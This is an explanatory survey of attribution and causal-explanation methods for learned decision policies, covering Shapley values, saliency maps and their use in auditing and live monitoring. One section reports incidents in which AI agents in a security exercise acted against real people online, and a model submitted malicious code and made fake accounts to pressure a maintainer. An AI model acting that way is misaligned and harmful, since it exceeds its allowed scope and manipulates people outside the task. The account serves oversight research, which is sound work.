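# Attribution and causal explanation of learned decision policies, and their use in monitoring

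## What does it mean to ask why a trained policy acted?

A learned decision policy is a trained function that turns what a system observes into what the system does. Examples include game-playing networks, the controllers of driverless cars, and language-model agents that read files, write code and run other software. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, determines how the policy behaves by adjusting its numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, until it performs well. A reader usually cannot point to any part of the resulting function as the reason for a given action. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to supply such reasons. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way of classifying what they explain.

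Many of these methods produce attributions. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed to one output of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from explanation in general, which also includes examples, rules and comparisons with cases that turned out differently. The attributions it surveys are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the model has been trained. The alternative is a policy simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. People use "why" to ask for several different things, and whether a list of scores explains why the policy acted depends on which of them is meant.

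### How a policy comes about

In the standard vocabulary, a policy and its environment interact in a loop. At each time step the environment is in some state, which is a full description of the situation. The policy receives an observation, which may be all or part of the state, and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input, while a stochastic one gives probabilities over the possible actions. For a language-model agent, the observation is the text in front of the model, including the results of its earlier commands, and the action is its next message or command.

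Reinforcement learning aims at the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula, which written out is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step from now contributes 8.1. Since chance plays a part in what happens, the quantity of interest is the expected return, the average over the ways things might go. The action-value function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If Q is 8 for braking and −20 for driving on, a policy that picks the action with the highest value will brake. That is already an answer of sorts to "why did it brake?", though a thin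 one, because it leaves open what in the situation made the two numbers so different.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of Q and after every step moves it towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Imitation learning needs no reward. It uses records of what an expert observed and did to fit a function that reproduces the expert's choices. Developers often combine the two, and language models typically learn to imitate human text before they go through reinforcement learning. Both methods adjust a policy according to its results in the situations it met during training. If two cues always appeared together in those situations, training does not force the policy to rely on the one that a person would call the reason.

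### A robot that brakes for an obstacle

A toy case makes the difficulty exact. A warehouse robot has two inputs. One is 1 when an obstacle is near and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 when a warning lamp is lit and 0 otherwise. The policy computes

brake score = 2 × (obstacle near) + 3 × (warning lamp lit)

and the robot brakes when the score is above 2.5. In the warehouse, an obstacle that comes near normally lights the lamp.

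| Case | Obstacle input | Lamp input | Score | Robot brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle present, lamp working | 1 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| Same scene, obstacle input blanked | 0 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Real obstacle taken away, so the lamp goes dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Obstacle present, lamp failed | 1 | 0 | 2 | no |

The lamp contributed most to the decision to brake because it supplied three of the five points. The robot also braked because of the obstacle, since in an empty aisle the lamp would have stayed dark and the robot would have driven on. Both explanations are true, the first of the arithmetic inside the policy and the second of the warehouse.

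The table also shows that the robot brakes exactly when the lamp input is 1. The obstacle input adds two points to the score but never changes the decision. If the bulb burns out, the robot will not brake for obstacles, which would surprise anyone who read "obstacle: 2, lamp: 3" as a sign that its braking depends on both.

Causal vocabulary keeps these statements apart. A structural causal model, as Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and of outside influences. The robot needs one equation besides the brake score:

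warning lamp lit = (obstacle near) × (lamp working)

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what its equation would have produced. Observing that the lamp is dark gives some evidence that the aisle is clear, but unscrewing the bulb to make it dark gives none. A variable's direct effect on an outcome is its effect with everything else held fixed, while its total effect also includes its effects through other variables. The obstacle's direct effect on the score is 2, and its total effect is 5 when the lamp works. The lamp's direct and total effects are both 3.

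A counterfactual describes what would have happened on a particular occasion if one thing had been different. Suppose the lamp fails one time in a hundred. An experimenter who repeatedly places obstacles in front of the robot will see it brake about 99 times in 100, which is a result about interventions. A counterfactual question is whether the robot would have braked for an obstacle last Tuesday at noon, when the aisle was empty and the lamp was dark. The answer is yes or no, depending on whether the lamp was working at that moment, which we can't tell because the aisle was empty. The best available estimate is a 99 per cent chance that the robot would have braked, but we still don't know whether it would have done so on that occasion.

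### Four questions in one

Attribution is meant to identify which inputs moved the output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) clarifies the limits of this question by distinguishing the true feature of an object from the number given to the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an experimenter can change the number without changing the object, as in the table row with the blanked input. The inputs cause the output in the same way that a program's arguments cause its result, and one can establish this without knowing how lamps and obstacles depend on each other.

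Other researchers think attribution reveals less about causes. Sarpong and Commey class most attribution methods, including every gradient-based method, as associational, and argue that the scores become causal only under assumptions about the data that authors rarely state. Wang and colleagues also class saliency maps, which show attribution scores as a heatmap over an image, as associational. This dispute is partly about terminology. Blanking an input and rerunning the policy establishes a causal fact about the policy, but drawing causal conclusions about the warehouse from that result requires the further assumptions.

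Which events in the world caused the action is therefore a separate question, and answering it requires knowing how the inputs affect one another. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that decides how much to irrigate a crop based on humidity, crop weight and radiation. Humidity affects the decision both directly and through crop weight. Their method counts both effects, but the user has to specify which variables influence which. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) identifies conditions under which a model's response to a changed input matches a direct cause in the world, and warns of the risk when a relevant variable is unobserved.

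The gap also appears on real machines. In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) trained a robot arm to move a lever to a target angle, using eight input numbers. They explained its actions with two versions of the Shapley value, which is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed. The common version treats the inputs as independent, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that such values can represent only direct effects. As the arm pushed the lever, this version gave more credit to the distances between gripper and lever, while the causal version gave more to the joint angles, because moving a joint changes those distances. Remman and colleagues found the causal ranking closer to human intuition. This support is modest because they examined three hand-picked moments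 and the ranking partly reflects the causal order they specified. Their software also required them to declare that the joints influence the gripper's opening, which they doubted.

The answer to "Because of what?" also depends on what is being compared. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) takes from philosophy the rule that a good explanation of why one thing happened rather than another cites a cause present in the first case and absent from the second. Oxygen does not explain why one barn burned and others did not, because they all had oxygen. By the same rule, the obstacle explains why the robot braked at noon and not a minute earlier, when the aisle was clear. If a second robot met the same obstacle under a dead lamp and drove into it, the working lamp explains why the first robot braked and the second did not.

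A third question people may ask is what internal process produced the action. Imagine another robot whose controller looks up the score in a stored list of the four input combinations instead of adding it up. It behaves exactly like the adding robot in every situation, so no experiment on its inputs will reveal the difference. Many attribution methods are implementation invariant, which Sarpong and Commey describe as giving identical attributions to functionally equivalent models. This property is sensible for comparing inputs, but it guarantees that the attributions cannot be used to tell the two robots apart.

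Answering questions about process therefore requires looking inside the network. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence by strength, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from the network's internal activations, those activations contain information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. The claim that a certain change would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt is counterfactual and needs still stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often word their conclusions as if they had stronger evidence than they do.

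Finally, someone may ask which actions led to the outcome. Say the robot brakes and a cart runs into it from behind. The cause may be the braking, or the robot's turn into a busy aisle half a minute earlier. Inspecting the policy is not enough to decide this, because the answer also depends on how the cart and everything else would have responded to different actions. Researchers have given this question little attention. Rachum and colleagues pooled three earlier surveys and counted 105 papers that explain single actions and 192 that explain whole policies, but only 11 that explain which moments of an episode mattered for its result.

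Some of a policy's behavior is puzzling only as a pattern across many actions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that answers one query in ten with the same pop song. Each recommendation is unremarkable on its own, and only the frequency needs explaining.

### Three uses of an explanation

The intended user of an explanation determines how quickly it is needed and how certain it must be. An auditor who examines a policy before deployment has days or weeks and can run a copy of the policy on any input. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, worked this way on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in *Investigating models for misalignment*. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a typical aim of such work, which is to keep developers from deploying a model that relies on spurious correlations. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares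 it to the structural inspection of a building, which matters most for rare events that past performance hardly covers. The auditor needs a high degree of certainty because the conclusion has to hold in situations that nobody has seen yet. An auditor of the braking robot has to discover that only the lamp determines whether it brakes, and a list of scores from ordinary days is not enough to show this because the lamp and the obstacle appear together on those days.

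A live monitor has to finish before the policy's action takes effect. That leaves a fraction of a second for a braking robot and perhaps a minute for an agent about to submit code. The monitor needs less certainty about any single case if it catches most dangerous actions and raises few enough false alarms that people keep heeding them. If a warning sign is reliable, the monitor may not need to identify why the policy acted at all. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) adds the problem of how much detail a human operator can use in the time available to respond. Monitoring can also continue for months after a model's release. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes tracking a medical model's explanations over that period to see whether they stay stable, which may reveal drift but will not stop a wrong decision as it happens.

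An investigation after an incident concerns one case and can be slow, but it needs records and must reach firm conclusions about that case. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) lists the recording of information for accident investigation among the open challenges. AISI had such an incident in July 2026. It had run one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. The team could stop the agents without knowing why they had acted, and AISI (2026) published an account of the reasons nearly three months later, on 23 October.

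In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that mistake explained the attack. The model had been continuing from a summary of earlier work. They added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then resumed the run with simulated internet responses. It took about four additions on average before the model, when asked directly, said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With sixteen additions, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a further section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of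 25 samples.

This is an intervention on the policy's input, and it counts against the simplest explanation, that the model attacked only because it lacked evidence that its target was real. It does not identify the process that produced the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Testing this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

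## How do attribution methods score the inputs to a decision?

The experiments on Mythos 5 changed one part of a policy's input and recorded what the policy did. Most attribution methods make a similar comparison for every input feature and turn the result into a score. They differ in how they change the input and which output they measure, so two methods can give different scores for the same decision even when both calculations are correct.

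### Gradients

The cheapest scores come from the gradient, the set of rates at which an output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount. For a policy that assigns an action value Q(s, a) to every action, the score of input i is

wᵢ = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂sᵢ

calculated at the actual state. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derive this score as the slope of a straight-line approximation to Q around the current image. When the inputs are pixels, the scores form a saliency map. Researchers also call it Jacobian saliency, after the matrix that holds such derivatives for several outputs at once.

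A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network with a single input x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Gradient maps can also be hard to interpret. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an unrealistic image.

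Other methods also work backwards through the network but replace the gradient with their own rules for dividing each neuron's output among its inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT are the best known. Sundararajan and colleagues show that these rules can give the same input different scores in two networks that compute the same function.

### Blurring and masking

Perturbation methods make a larger change and rerun the policy. Greydanus and colleagues blur one small region of a game frame at a time:

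I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen location and fades to 0 around it, so the blur affects only that spot. In the game Pong, blurring the spot where the ball is hides its exact position from the policy. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that the policy might react to.

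The region's score is half the squared change in the policy's output:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of logits, the raw action scores that the network converts into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel across and down, which on their frames of 80 by 80 pixels means 256 reruns per map. Their policies also have a memory of earlier frames. Because the blur touches only the current frame, the map leaves out whatever the policy already remembers.

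Squaring removes the sign, so the map cannot show whether a region spoke for the action or against it. The object maps of Li and colleagues keep the sign. Their program finds the objects in a frame by comparing it with small template images, paints over one object in the background colour, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive w means that the object raises the policy's estimate of the action's return, and a negative w means that the object lowers it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pixel map marked only a vague region around the player, while the object map showed which items mattered and how much.

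*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes two general-purpose alternatives. RISE repeatedly covers random parts of the image, and a pixel's score is in effect the average value of the chosen action across the masks that left that pixel visible. LIME divides the image into patches, blanks random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the results. The model's coefficients are the patches' scores.

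All these scores depend on what replaces the original input. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so a black patch deletes an object, but on a bright background it would add one. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) use experiments to test whether saliency maps support the conclusions people draw from them.

### Scores for the chosen action

Part of the input can affect a policy's output without being relevant to the action being explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, so earlier methods mark that queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different move more attractive but leaves the bishop move as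 good as before. A method that adds up changes over all moves marks this pawn as important too.

Their method, SARFA, has two ingredients. It first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1, with the softmax function:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The sum runs over all actions a′. The fall in the chosen action's share when a feature is removed is Δp. If the removal lowers every value equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0. SARFA then leaves the chosen action out, computes shares among the remaining actions, and measures how far the removal shifts them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This gives K = 1 / (1 + D), which is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they are reshuffled. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

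S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A made-up position with three moves shows the effect. The policy chooses move A. The third column gives the result of applying the squared-change formula to the three values, and the fourth gives the fall in A's value, as in object masking.

| Piece removed | Values of A, B, C | Squared change, all moves | Fall in A's value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 1 | – | – | – |
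| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |

Only the knight supports move A specifically. The squared change cannot distinguish the knight from the pawn, and the fall in A's value credits the queen, whose effect isn't specific to any one move. SARFA removes the queen's credit entirely but discounts the pawn only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.46. Its formula therefore reduces the second problem but doesn't eliminate it, at least when the values are this close together.

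Puri and colleagues also gave chess puzzles to 40 skilled players. The players solved 72 per cent with SARFA's maps, 57 per cent with no map, and only 41 per cent with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, apparently because those maps highlighted so many irrelevant pieces. This is good evidence that SARFA points people to the pieces that matter in a puzzle, but weaker evidence about which pieces influenced Stockfish's choice of move, since a map could help players even if it marked pieces that Stockfish's choice did not depend on.

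### Attention weights

Language models and many newer policies contain attention layers, which compute numbers that look like ready-made attributions. At each position in the input, an attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector kⱼ from every position j it can draw on. It turns the results into weights and uses them to mix the value vectors vⱼ:

αⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d), output = Σ αⱼvⱼ

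where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so it is tempting to read a weight of 0.9 on a word as "90 per cent of the reason".

An attention weight measures the proportion in which one head mixes in the vector from a position. The effect on the head's output also depends on the vector itself. If two positions have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 but values of 0.1 and 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5, so the position with the smaller weight contributes more. Later layers may then amplify the result, cancel it or not use it. In a deep network, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words, so a large weight on that position does not necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

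### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to repair the failure on flat stretches. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input meant to stand for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

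For the one-input network above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½ and the score 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the scores.

The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input scores ½. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, because only x₂ has changed. Similarly, with a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the frame scores 0, no matter how much the policy relies on that spot being empty.

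Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a few reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It provides four sets of requirements, each of which does identify the method uniquely within a defined class. These results are a reason to prefer integrated gradients only for users who have a reason to insist on one of those sets.

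### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a joint result among the players who produced it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) introduces them with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, but none can do so alone. If the parties join a coalition in random order, each is equally likely to complete the majority, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓ despite the difference in seats.

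For a policy, the players are the n input features. Let v(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where |C| is the number of features in C and the sum runs over every set C that does not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to that set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

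Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total to be divided, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes the result gets 0, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the two games' scores. Researchers were already using Shapley values to explain the predictions of trained models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several attribution methods into a single framework called SHAP.

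The proof takes v as given, however, and a trained network has no built-in answer for missing features, since it needs a number in every slot. Someone has to decide what v means, and researchers mostly choose between two definitions:

- Independent replacement: v(C) = E[f(x_C, X_rest)]. The known features keep their actual values, and the others take values from ordinary cases, regardless of what is already known.
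- Conditioning: v(C) = E[f(X) | X_C = x_C]. The average runs only over cases that agree with the known features.

The definitions coincide if the features are statistically independent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that when features are dependent, the results differ so much that the uniqueness proof does not help in choosing a method. Two further variants, *Causal Shapley Values* and *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), also use the causal order of the features.

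### Three sets of scores for the braking robot

The warehouse robot computes a brake score of 2 × (obstacle near) + 3 × (warning lamp lit). Suppose an obstacle is near half the time and the lamp always works, so both inputs are 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest. The average score is then 2.5. On one occasion both inputs are 1, so the score is 5.

The gradient is 2 for the obstacle and 3 for the lamp. These are the coefficients, so they would be the same even if obstacles were rare or the lamp were unreliable.

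Shapley values need v for each set of known features:

| Features known | v with independent replacement | v with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Obstacle only | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 5 |
| Lamp only | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

With independent replacement, the lamp contributes its average of 1.5 when only the obstacle is known. The obstacle adds 1 whether it comes first (from 2.5 to 3.5) or second (from 4 to 5), so its Shapley value is 1. The lamp adds 1.5 in either order. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the shortcut for any linear model, which is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean: 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 for the obstacle and 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 for the lamp.

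With conditioning, learning that an obstacle is near also reveals that the lamp is lit, so the expected score rises to 5. Whichever feature comes first adds 2.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.25 when averaged over the two orders.

The lamp scores 3, 1.5 or 1.25 for the same decision, and it either outranks the obstacle or ties with it. All three calculations are correct. The 3 is a rate of change. The 1.5 is the lamp's share of the difference between this decision's score and the average score when the two inputs can vary separately. The 1.25 is its share of the same difference when the inputs vary only as they do in the warehouse. Integrated gradients can reproduce either of the unequal pairs of scores, depending on the baseline. A baseline of an empty aisle gives the obstacle 2 and the lamp 3, and a baseline at the average inputs gives them 1 and 1.5.

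Conditioning can give a nonzero score to an input the model doesn't use, which many people find unacceptable. If the robot ignored the lamp and computed only 2 × (obstacle near), conditioning would still give both features 0.5. Janzing and colleagues use an example of this form to argue for independent replacement, which gives an unused input 0 and matches what happens when someone sets the inputs from outside. The problem also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes, and conditioning gave nonzero scores to the seven of ten features that the model did not use.

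Beechey and colleagues nevertheless prefer conditioning for policies. Replacing inputs independently can give a policy combinations that belong to no valid state, and they consider its response to these uninterpretable. This objection is strong for a board game, where the rules always exclude certain positions, but weaker for the robot. An obstacle with an unlit lamp never occurs while the bulb works, but an auditor would want to examine exactly that case.

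Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between independent replacement and conditioning should depend on the purpose, and they ran an experiment to support each method. In a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by independent replacement. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, conditioning found more of the 40. Each experiment tests for what one of the definitions measures, so neither shows that one definition is better in general. The loan experiment is closer to the question of what moved a particular policy.

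### Which output to explain

An attribution method can explain several outputs for a policy, whereas an image classifier has one obvious choice, the score of the label it chose. The usual candidates for a policy are the probability of the action, its value Q(s, a), its advantage, and the expected return from the state, V(s). These can depend on different features.

The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than what the policy would get on average from that state. For a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q, the advantage of the chosen action is always 0, so one can subtract the plain average of Q over all actions instead. In the earlier example, Q was 8 for braking and −20 for driving on, so the average is −6 and braking is 14 above it. If a low battery takes 5 off both values, giving 3 and −25, braking is still 14 above the average. An attribution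 of Q would mark the battery as important, but an attribution of the advantage would give it a score of 0 because it does not favour either action.

Real policies show the same split. Huber and colleagues found that every method they tested except SARFA regularly highlighted the on-screen score in Atari games, which is a good sign of how well the game is going but little help in deciding where to move next. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Breakout policy with separate outputs for action and value. Its action map came to centre on the ball and paddle, and its value map on the corner of the wall where breaking through would earn many points. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a network that estimates state value and advantage in separate streams, each with its own gradient map.

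Attributions can also change when the output is the robot's decision instead of its brake score. The decision is 1 for braking and 0 for driving on. With both inputs at 1, the gradient is 0 for each because no tiny change in the inputs changes the decision. Independent replacement gives the obstacle 0 and the lamp 0.5 because only the lamp determines whether the robot brakes. Conditioning gives each input 0.25. When the output was the brake score, all three calculations gave the obstacle a nonzero value.

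### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues turn the choice of output into a framework called SVERL. It separates behaviour (what the policy does), outcome (the return it actually obtains) and prediction (an estimate of that return, made by the policy or by an observer). Each has its own characteristic function, the technical name for v:

- Behaviour: the average probability of action a over the states that share the known features, weighted by how often the policy visits them.
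- Outcome: the expected return if the policy has to act on the known features alone whenever it is in this state, but sees everything elsewhere.
- Prediction: the average estimated return over the states that share the known features, again weighted by visits.

For continuous actions such as steering angles, where any exact action has probability 0, the behaviour version uses the average action instead.

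The example is a vehicle that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and at the second it points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Left and right are equally good at the first junction, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map.

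| Junction | What is explained | Neither feature known | Both known | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Outcome | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Prediction | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Outcome | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | Prediction | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

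At the first junction, the sign changes the vehicle's actions but not the outcome. The prediction scores there are negative because the sign shows that the goal is still far away. A feature can also affect the outcome without helping to predict it. In noughts and crosses between perfect players, every position leads to a draw, so no square helps to predict the result and all the prediction scores are 0. But if the opponent threatens to complete a line, the two squares that form the threat get the highest outcome scores, because a player who could not see them might fail to block.

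The table also shows the weakness of conditioning. The vehicle follows only the arrow, but distance gets half the credit for its behaviour because distance identifies the junction just as well on this route. Independent replacement would give direction 0.5 and distance 0. The framework allows either definition, so this objection applies to its default, not to its separation of behaviour, outcome and prediction.

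### Sampling and learned shortcuts

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2ⁿ sets of features. Beechey and colleagues describe a game of Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 grid, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit of exact calculation. The simplest approximation draws random orders of the features and averages what each feature adds. Sarpong and Commey note that the variance of this estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a sample of feature sets.

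In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) argue against using sampling to estimate Shapley values for policies, because the work has to be repeated for each state and whenever training changes the policy. Their system, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to estimate the values instead. One network takes a state with some features hidden and is trained to predict the policy's action probabilities. Different states look alike once features are hidden, so the best the network can do is learn the average of their probabilities, which is exactly the characteristic function for behaviour. Another network outputs all the Shapley values at once. It is trained to make the scores of the features in each sampled set C add up to v(C) − v(∅), where ∅ is the set with no features known, and a final correction spreads any remaining gap equally over the features.

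Outcomes are harder to attribute to features because each combination of a state and a feature set defines a slightly different policy with its own expected return. FastSVERL estimates these returns with a single value network that takes the state and the feature set as additional inputs.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that networks trained to score inputs for their effect on behaviour give exact values if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. Training in practice doesn't guarantee either condition. The proof also covers only states that the policy visits, so it doesn't guarantee accurate scores in unfamiliar situations. Once trained, such a network produces scores far faster than the full calculation, which matters for any use while the policy is running.

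### What each score asserts

- A gradient score is the rate at which the chosen output changes per unit of change in one input, for very small changes around the actual input and with all other inputs held fixed.
- A blurring or masking score is the size of the change in the chosen output when one particular substitute replaces one region or object and the rest of the input stays the same.
- A SARFA score is the harmonic mean of the chosen action's loss of softmax share when a feature is removed and the degree to which the other actions keep their relative standing.
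- An attention weight is the proportion in which one attention head mixed in the vector from one position.
- An integrated-gradients score is the part of the output's change from a stated baseline that builds up through one input as all inputs move together in a straight line to their actual values.
- A Shapley value with independent replacement is the average change in the expected output when one input is set to its actual value, over all orders of setting the inputs, while those not yet set vary as usual regardless of the rest.
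- A Shapley value with conditioning is the average change in the expected output when an observer learns the value of one feature, over all orders of learning them.

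## Do conclusions drawn from saliency maps survive experiments?

An attribution score describes only one output of a policy, but researchers have often used saliency maps to support much broader conclusions. The best-known case comes from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Trained policies often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball to the top rows. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel strongly, which seems to show that the policy has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this conclusion and two others by changing the game and recording how the maps and the play responded. Researchers still cite their 2020 conference paper as the main critique of saliency maps for policies.

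### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers that cited one of four methods for making saliency maps: gradients, blurring, object masking or attention. They found 46 claims about how a policy behaves in 11 of these papers. In all 46, the researchers took a salient area to be what the policy was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence. For one of these, the researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man policy had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet beside a familiar route. The policy went past without eating it.

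Some claims were impossible to test. According to one, a policy playing a submarine game had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. It is hard to say what observation would prove this wrong. Atrey and colleagues also warn that people learn games by sorting what they see into objects and purposes, and then expect to find the same objects and purposes in a heatmap. They recommend writing every claim in a fixed form:

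concept X is salient ⟹ the policy has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B

In the tunnel example, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the policy has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. This can be tested, because if the tunnel is moved, the saliency should move with it.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

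Testing such a prediction requires a different kind of change from the one that produced the map. Atrey and colleagues draw the system as a causal diagram. The game's hidden state includes the positions of the ball, the paddle and every brick. A rendering function turns this state into pixels, the network turns the pixels into action scores, and a long series of actions makes up the behaviour that people see. A saliency method changes the pixels directly. The blurred or masked frame is usually one the game could never have drawn, so the network's response to it may mean little.

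Atrey and colleagues intervene on the game state instead and let the game draw the frame. They did this with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can set every part of the state. The warehouse robot's table made the same distinction between blanking the obstacle input and taking the obstacle away. Atrey and colleagues sort interventions into three classes by what else changes along with the pixels:

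| Intervention | Game state changes? | Concept under test changes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | no | no | Adding noise that a person would not notice |
| Semantics-preserving | yes | no | Mirroring the whole scene |
| Fat-hand | yes | yes | Moving the player's character to a new position |

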